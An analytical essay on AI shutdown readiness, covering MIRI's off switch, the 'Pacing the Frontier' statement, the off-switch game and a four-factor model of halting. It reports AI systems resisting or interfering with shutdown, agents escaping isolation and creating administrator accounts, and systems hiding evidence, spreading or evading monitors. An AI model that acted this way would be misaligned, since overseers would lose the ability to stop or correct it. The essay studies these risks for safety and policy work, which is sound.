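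They believe that the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they favour an eventual halt. But they treat building the switch and using it as separate decisions. Much of the machinery would take years to build, so a government that waited to start until it wanted a halt would be too late. They think even people who doubt the danger should accept that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development.

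According to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, governments might use the switch after a "warning shot", an AI disaster that convinced them of a greater danger to come. They would first deal with the immediate threat, then pause development for months or years while they negotiated a lasting agreement. They might also act without a warning shot, since there may not be one before a catastrophe.

The argument for keeping the option of a halt open is strong, but doing so has drawbacks even if nobody uses it. Governments would have to track chips and inspect data centres from the start, and whoever ran the system would gain power over a major industry. The proposal is also far from a design. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that plans for an off switch lack a concrete goal, and their roughly 400 research questions include who should control it. They suggest that a first version might cover only the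 United States.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) to deal with emerging risks and strengthen oversight. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that they asked for the means to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now.

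SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison put the number at 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

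Like MIRI, the signatories want to build the means to halt before deciding whether to use them. But the statement doesn't commit anyone to a halt, and people who reject MIRI's view of extinction risk could sign it.

Some critics suspect AI companies of supporting regulation to keep out smaller competitors, or of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), himself a signatory, replies that every signatory he knows is sincere. He is probably right about his acquaintances, but sincere employees can still support a rule that helps their employer. A better test is whether the tools would restrict large companies as much as small ones.

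The support also suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would rather continue even if all the others slowed down. If its leaders would prefer to slow down together, they need confidence that the others will do the same, and reliable monitoring might be enough to provide it. If they would still prefer to race, an agreement would also need penalties. Signing a statement requires little sacrifice, so signatures can't show which of these the leaders prefer.

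The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked for more than preparation in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September. They called on frontier laboratories to immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing development.

### Who could misuse the switch?

Anyone who can stop the world's AI chips has great power over the companies and countries that depend on them. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown and expects many states to refuse to give a foreign authority that power.

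One answer is to divide control among several governments. Ansari describes a proposal that would require either all or a majority of them to approve a chip's licence. Under a dead man's switch, chips stop if approval is refused, so if five governments must all approve, any one of them can shut down the others' chips. If three approvals are enough, three governments have to refuse before anything stops. Requiring all five to approve makes it easy to halt a dangerous system, but equally easy for one government to blackmail a rival by threatening to refuse.

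The signing keys are another weakness. An attacker who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and one who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places and requiring more than one party to sign.

MIRI argues that an off switch built by many countries is less likely to lead to authoritarian rule than one imposed by a single country after it wins a race for advanced AI. That is plausible, but Barnett and Scher still rate their own proposal as carrying a medium risk of locking the world into harmful conditions, such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They give today's light regulation the same rating.

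### Would everyone comply?

A developer might evade a limit on each chip by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Limits on the connections between chips are also becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving.

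Ansari therefore argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell if someone has tampered with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle. They found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s, but could not prevent the country from announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. For AI, detection helps only if other countries have time to respond before the cheating country finishes training its model.

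Countries that comply first may also lose ground to those that comply later or not at all. Barnett and Scher suggest that if the United States had a large enough lead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate. The sacrifice would show other countries that it was serious. If the lead were small, China would have to pause at the same time, and each country would need a way to check on the other before either stopped.

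This objection is much weaker for short halts. A company that stops a run for an hour to investigate an alarm loses almost none of its lead, so it need not wait for rivals or a treaty. A company that pauses for several months could lose its place in the market, and such a pause is much harder to sustain unless others agree to pause too.

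## If a highly capable system could defeat a halt, is readiness still worth having?

OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation in July, but OpenAI does not report that they blocked the responders who ended their runs. A more capable system might block them. If it could defeat any halt, a developer's machinery, authority and practice for stopping it would all fail in the emergency that matters most.

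### The case that a halt would fail

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* takes its title from a question that officials at Britain's foreign ministry asked its author. The answer describes six properties that can make any system hard to turn off:

- Rapidity: it gains power or does damage before anyone can react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice its power, or don't realise that its effects are harmful.
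- Robustness: it has no single point of failure, so someone has to find and stop many separate parts.
- Dependence: turning it off would damage other things that people value.
- Defence: it can deter or resist the attempt, for example through cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection.
- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows.

The sceptical argument about AI draws on several of these:

1. A capable system can foresee that people may try to stop it.
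2. It can hide the evidence that would lead them to do so.
3. It can spread to machines its operators do not control.
4. It can become so useful that people refuse to turn it off.
5. Hiding, spreading or becoming indispensable could each be enough to defeat a halt.
6. Nobody can therefore rely on a halt against such a system.

Some evidence already supports these premises. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were detected in all ten. Software is also easy to copy, and engineers routinely design online services to keep running when some machines lose power.

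According to the essay, dependence on AI systems will cause the earliest practical difficulties. Businesses will come to rely on the systems, and some users will become emotionally attached to them or worry about their welfare. This obstacle can arise without any planning by a system. Preparation can also reduce it more directly than the other obstacles, since a customer with a working fallback has less reason to oppose a shutdown.

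The argument shows at most that a halt may fail against one kind of system. A sceptic who concludes that halting mechanisms are not worth building also has to show that such systems account for nearly all the danger, or that preparing for a halt makes matters worse. The essay does not draw that conclusion. It says faster shutdown mechanisms "may be a minor palliative" against a system that gains power quickly, and that the most reliable remedy is to avoid building systems that people cannot turn off.

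### Why a system might resist

A system can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running, so it could resist a shutdown even without a survival instinct.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Suppose that, by the machine's estimate, the action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a person who knows their own interests will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A machine whose goal is to do what is best for the person will therefore wait.

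The machine's incentive to wait depends on its own uncertainty and on how well the person decides. If the machine is sure the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by asking. If the person chooses wrongly four times in ten, waiting is worth only 3.2, so the machine would do better to act without asking.

Other work suggests that it is hard to build AI systems that are willing to be shut down. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) proves three theorems which, as Perez summarises them, show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive. In controlled tests that Perez reviews, frontier models from several companies have interfered with shutdown, but the scenarios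 were artificial and cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

In earlier work, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them, unless its learning algorithm has the right properties. Rehearsing halts on live training runs could therefore teach a system to do either. A developer could reduce this risk by running drills at random times and leaving the interrupted attempts out of the training data.

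Two proposed solutions would also need institutions that were ready to act, even if the designs worked perfectly. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues would have a system put obeying a stop command above every other objective, because no finite penalty can guarantee obedience. They acknowledge that the surrounding infrastructure must be able to cope when the system stops. Vincent Conitzer suggests building a system whose main goal is to be switched off. While it is too weak to achieve this, it would do useful work as a secondary goal. If it became capable enough to defeat its containment, it would shut itself down. The scheme protects people only if developers then "immediately stop creating stronger AI", which requires someone with the authority and will to make them stop.

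### What the operator still controls

Perez's main reply to the sceptical argument is that even a model that plans to resist shutdown can act only through ordinary software, which an administrator can cut off. He concludes that, to make a model stop, developers should rely on controls it cannot alter, disable or get around, rather than on instructions or training.

This is a good reply as long as the operator controls every program and credential the model can use. In July, OpenAI no longer had that control over its agents, which had created administrator accounts and used other companies' systems. A capable system might also persuade an employee to restore its access. Perez himself warns that a system can corrupt the evidence for a stop. An administrator may then have a working control but see no reason to use it.

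The case for readiness is strongest early in an emergency, when a system still depends on machines its operator can identify. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period in which a system has begun acting independently but has not yet established itself elsewhere. A halt during that period could succeed when one a day later would fail. Whether a system can defeat a halt therefore depends partly on how long people take to order one.

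Some controls might work even later. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. For example, power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation. He wants to make recovery possible, even if extremely costly, in emergencies where it would otherwise be impossible. But experts would first have to list every assumption on which recovery depends, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage such a large project. A manual shutdown would also help only if somebody were willing to turn off the power.

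### Emergencies without a resisting system

Many emergencies will not involve a system that resists shutdown. A thief may use a stolen password to run an ordinary model, a customer may get past a model's safeguards, or an engineer may give an agent the wrong permissions. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June to comply with a government order prompted by fears of what people might make the model do, and neither side suggested that the model had resisted anything.

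Even when the system itself goes wrong, it may do so without a plan. According to Perez, the common failure in realistic tests is gradual drift, in which an agent takes small, apparently sensible steps until it crosses a line. He cites a study in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That warning would be useful to an organisation that could act on it within those few steps, which for a fast agent would usually require an automatic pause.

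However, past incidents are a poor guide to what more capable systems will do. Perez cites Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a more capable system may attempt only what it expects to get away with. People would then see fewer warning signs as the danger grew. A sceptic can accept that most emergencies will be ordinary and still argue that one undetected takeover would do more harm than all of them combined. Ordinary emergencies show that readiness has some value, but not how much it protects against the worst case.

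### Who makes the argument for readiness?

The first reason to prepare for a halt is to reduce delay. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert and could have stopped the run, but its staff decided not to. If a company has already settled who may order a halt, staff do not have to find that person or argue about their authority. If they have practised, they know which credentials to revoke and what evidence to keep. Restart conditions help prevent them from ending the halt before anyone understands the cause. These preparations help whether the emergency comes from a scheming model, a criminal or a faulty configuration file.

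Readiness also keeps a longer halt possible. During the first hour of a halt, staff can look for other copies of the model and collect evidence to show a regulator. If the danger proves serious, the company or the government can extend the halt. Without that first hour, they may have to decide on a longer halt after the model has spread, or after so many customers rely on it that few officials would support stopping it.

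Several people have defended parts of this argument, but for different purposes. On 26 November 2025, Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, repeated its warning to a Canadian parliamentary committee that people would probably lose control of a superintelligent system built with anything like today's techniques (House of Commons, 2025). He later described MIRI's proposed off switch as a "technical, institutional and legal capability" to restrict the most advanced AI if the political will existed (openparliament.ca).

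Bourgon doubts that people could control a superintelligent system, which is consistent with his plan to use the off switch before anyone builds one. The switch would then act on companies, data centres and chips rather than on a system that might outwit a government. It would work over months and years, so it would not require the ability to stop an agent within minutes.

*Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes a broader case for preparation. It assumes that AI may transform society within ten years, that its risks and benefits are deeply uncertain, that governments will have to oversee it to some degree, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. It concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well.

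Most of their proposals concern information and people. Companies would report on their most advanced models, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and governments would improve their own testing and hire more experts. A reserve corps of specialists from private companies could advise officials in an emergency. Before any emergency, government agencies would also set up secure ways to share information, because they could not do so at short notice. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, endorsed all the recommendations (Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*).

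Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost of such a measure a thousand times over. This test is a weak guide to policy, because almost any proposal could pass it, and governments have few experts and limited time. Their argument about lead times is more convincing. An agency can buy computers in a month, but it may need years to recruit people who can judge whether a company's evidence is sound.

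Winter and Bullock deliberately do not propose wider emergency powers. They accept that some disasters would require quick and decisive government action, but worry that officials could use the same powers to punish opponents or entrench themselves. Critics might say that better-staffed agencies will still look for reasons to intervene. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials should oversee the agencies, and that reporting rules and better testing are harder to abuse than a power to shut companies down. Their essay therefore supports preparing officials to judge whether a halt is warranted more than it supports giving them the power to order one.

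Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, puts more weight on the shutdown mechanism itself. He told Canadian parliamentarians that AI chips should allow remote shutdown, and that the need for "a reliable off-switch" grows as AI becomes more powerful. Gruetzemacher connects the two approaches by arguing that leaders will be more willing to authorise drastic containment if they know society can survive it.

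Bourgon wants enforceable limits on development, Winter and Bullock want competent regulators, and Aguirre and Gruetzemacher both want the shutdown to work. None of them makes the stronger claim that halting mechanisms matter mainly because they prepare institutions, and would be worth building even if they could not contain a capable system, so that claim needs its own argument.

### A model with four factors

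One way to test the claim is to break a successful halt into four factors:

success = detection × decision × execution × non-resistance

Detection is the probability that someone notices the problem in time. Decision is the probability that a person with authority then orders a halt, and execution is the probability that staff carry it out correctly. Non-resistance is the probability that the system does not defeat the halt. The numbers below are invented.

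| Institution and system | Detection | Decision | Execution | Non-resistance | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unready, system does not resist | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Ready, system does not resist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Unready, system usually defeats a halt | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Ready, system usually defeats a halt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

In the model, readiness makes success about 3.7 times as likely, both against a system that does not resist and against one that defeats nine halts in ten. It prevents 56 more failures in every 100 emergencies in the first case, but only between five and six more in the second, where about 92 still end in failure. The model therefore supports the sceptic's view that readiness cannot make a system of the second kind safe, though readiness still prevents some failures.

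Better decisions account for the largest part of the improvement. Raising the decision factor alone from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the chance of a successful halt from 21 to 38 per cent when the system does not resist. These results depend on invented starting values, but a low value for the decision factor fits what happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

The benefit also has to cover the cost. On the earlier assumptions, monitoring a run on 100,000 accelerators costs about $175 million a year, and monthly drills cost about $3 million. If these measures produced all the improvement in the table and there was one emergency a year, they would pay for themselves when the loss at stake exceeded about $320 million if the system did not resist, or $3.2 billion if it did. If an emergency with a resisting system happened only once a century, the threshold would be about $320 billion. People who fear a permanent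 loss of control have far larger losses in mind, so they cannot dismiss readiness merely because it usually fails.

Rare but extreme emergencies can account for most of the benefit of readiness. Suppose one emergency in ten involves a system that resists being halted, and does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Readiness would then reduce total expected harm by about 10 per cent, and more than half of that reduction would come from these extreme emergencies, even though a halt usually fails in them.

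The factors also make each other more valuable. If researchers raised non-resistance from 0.1 to 0.5, an unready institution's chance of success would rise by about 8 percentage points, and a ready one's by about 31. Better containment would achieve little at a company that did not notice the problem or could not decide to stop. Containment researchers therefore have a reason to care about on-call rotas and the authority to order a halt, even if they think these measures will fail against today's designs.

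### Does resistance leave the other factors alone?

Multiplying the four numbers is valid if each is the probability of success at that step given success at the earlier ones. But the calculation also assumes that a system's resistance leaves the other three numbers unchanged, which is doubtful. A system that can defeat a halt can probably also hide from its monitors, so the high detection figure may not apply to it.

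Suppose such a system cuts the probability of detection to 0.2, however well prepared the institution is. If the probability that the system does not resist the halt is 0.1, a ready institution succeeds in only 1.7 per cent of emergencies and an unready one in 0.7 per cent. Readiness still more than doubles the chance of success, but the gain shrinks from nearly six percentage points to one. Anthropic's monitoring tests suggest that repeated checks may not solve the detection problem. If a monitor cannot detect a particular attack, adding a different kind of monitor will help more than running the same one ten times.

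Readiness can also raise non-resistance, if a quick halt catches the system before it has spread. If non-resistance is 0.1 for a slow institution and 0.4 for a fast one, with the other factors as in the table, the chance of success is 2 per cent for the slow institution and 31 per cent for the fast one. The value of readiness against a capable system therefore depends heavily on whether the system stays well hidden until it acts or reveals itself while it is still easy to isolate. Nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

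Preparing for the side effects of a halt can also improve decisions about whether to order one. Shutting down networks or power stations would interrupt supplies of food, medicine and water, so officials might hesitate even if they believed the danger was real. A better shutdown switch would not reduce that hesitation, but more resilient supplies could, and Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening them partly for that reason. They would also help in other disasters.

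Gruetzemacher also makes a much more speculative argument, that credible containment might deter an AI system by making a takeover harder to plan. But a system that expected its operators to respond quickly might instead wait and hide more carefully, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system that expects to be replaced soon might take large risks. Developers should not count deterrence as part of their protection until there is evidence about how systems respond to such threats.

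Finally, the model treats a halt as either a success or a failure. But stopping half the copies of a hacking agent, which the model counts as a failure, may halve the number of victims. In that case, readiness is worth more than the table implies. If the remaining copies can multiply, a partial halt may only delay the damage, and the value of readiness depends on how people use the extra time.

### False confidence

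Preparation can make people feel safer than they are. This is a version of Thierer's worry about a false baseline of safety, applied to a company's voluntary efforts as well as to laws. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that these policies made the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a human check that people could not perform. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and their attention fades when they rarely have to intervene.

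Halt drills carry a similar danger because they usually measure how staff perform when the system does not resist. A company might succeed in 77 per cent of its drills and assume it would do as well against a capable system, when its actual success rate would be 8 per cent or lower. More drills of the same kind would increase the company's confidence in the 77 per cent figure without correcting it.

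The company can reduce this danger by reporting resistance separately. It should say which ways of defeating a halt it has and has not tested, and let outsiders attack the monitoring and shutdown tools. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. Such a test can reveal faults, but it cannot show that a system more capable than the testers would find no others.

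Drills can give a company false confidence, so it needs to be careful about what it concludes from them. That risk is a poor reason to avoid drills, because a company that has never practised may also overestimate its ability to halt a model. Staff who have watched a halt miss three copies of a model will probably trust their tools less than staff who have only read the plan.

### Rehearsing the wrong emergency

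Practice can also teach people the wrong response. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control from a system deliberately working against its operators. The last row of the table shows what could happen if responders confused the two.

| | Accidental loss of control | Deliberate resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Several trading agents react to one another too fast for people to intervene | A system seeks power and conceals its actions |
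| Recommended response | An automatic circuit breaker that separates the systems | A series of increasingly severe measures, each authorised at a higher level |
| When to restore service | Soon after people remove the cause | Only after people verify that the threat has gone |
| Danger of using the other response | Waiting for approval lets the failure spread | A quick reset gives the system another chance |

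OpenAI made a mistake similar to the one in the last cell when it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It had repaired the flaws in its server, as it might after an ordinary breakdown, but the agents soon found another way onto the internet. A team that had practised only fast recovery would also be inclined to repair the flaws and resume.

Responders may not know at first which kind of emergency they face. They can stop the system quickly either way, then delay the restart until they have ruled out deliberate resistance. This costs more than an immediate reset, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that an extra hour of idle time costs little compared with a serious emergency. The delay is harder to justify for a model that hospitals or banks rely on, so those customers need a fallback while the investigation continues.

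Drills should therefore vary the cause and hide it from participants, because a company that practises a single script may master it without getting better at recognising when it does not apply. The alert might come from a faulty program in one exercise, an intruder using a stolen account in another, and an agent that has altered its logs in a third. Some skills, such as reaching the person in charge and preserving evidence, are useful in all three.

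Even varied drills cannot cover the largest emergencies. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes: local measures affecting at most a single data centre, restrictions on critical infrastructure such as networks and groups of data centres, and widespread shutdowns of infrastructure such as power. A laboratory can practise the local measures every month, but nobody can switch off a country's electricity to test its officials. Governments can still rehearse the decision, and he suggests using a response only when the harm from the emergency is roughly as large as the harm the response would cause.

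### A licence to take more risk

The most serious objection is that readiness will make developers or governments accept dangers they would otherwise avoid. A company might start a risky training run because it believes it can stop the run in time. Legislators might require a kill switch instead of limiting what companies may build. Gruetzemacher presents his measures as politically easier than slowing AI development. That is a practical advantage, but it also makes them an attractive substitute for slowing down.

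In the model, readiness reduces failed halts from 79 to about 23 per cent of emergencies when the system does not resist. There would have to be 3.4 times as many emergencies to cancel that benefit. Against a system that defeats nine halts in ten, readiness reduces failures only from 97.9 to 92.3 per cent, and an increase of just over 6 per cent in the number of emergencies would cancel the benefit.

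A developer that has practised halting can therefore reasonably take on somewhat more of its ordinary work, such as testing weaker agents in a closed environment. That practice justifies almost no additional work with a system that might resist a halt. The developer should make the case for containing such a system without assuming that a halt would work, and should not start the run if it cannot make that case. The ability to halt would still be useful as a last precaution.

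This rule would be difficult to enforce. A developer under pressure can convince itself that its next model is still of the ordinary kind, and the model might hide evidence that it isn't. Someone outside the project would have to judge where the boundary lies and be able to prevent the run from starting. Blocking the run would also be a use of stopping authority, at a point when the system does not yet exist and so cannot resist.
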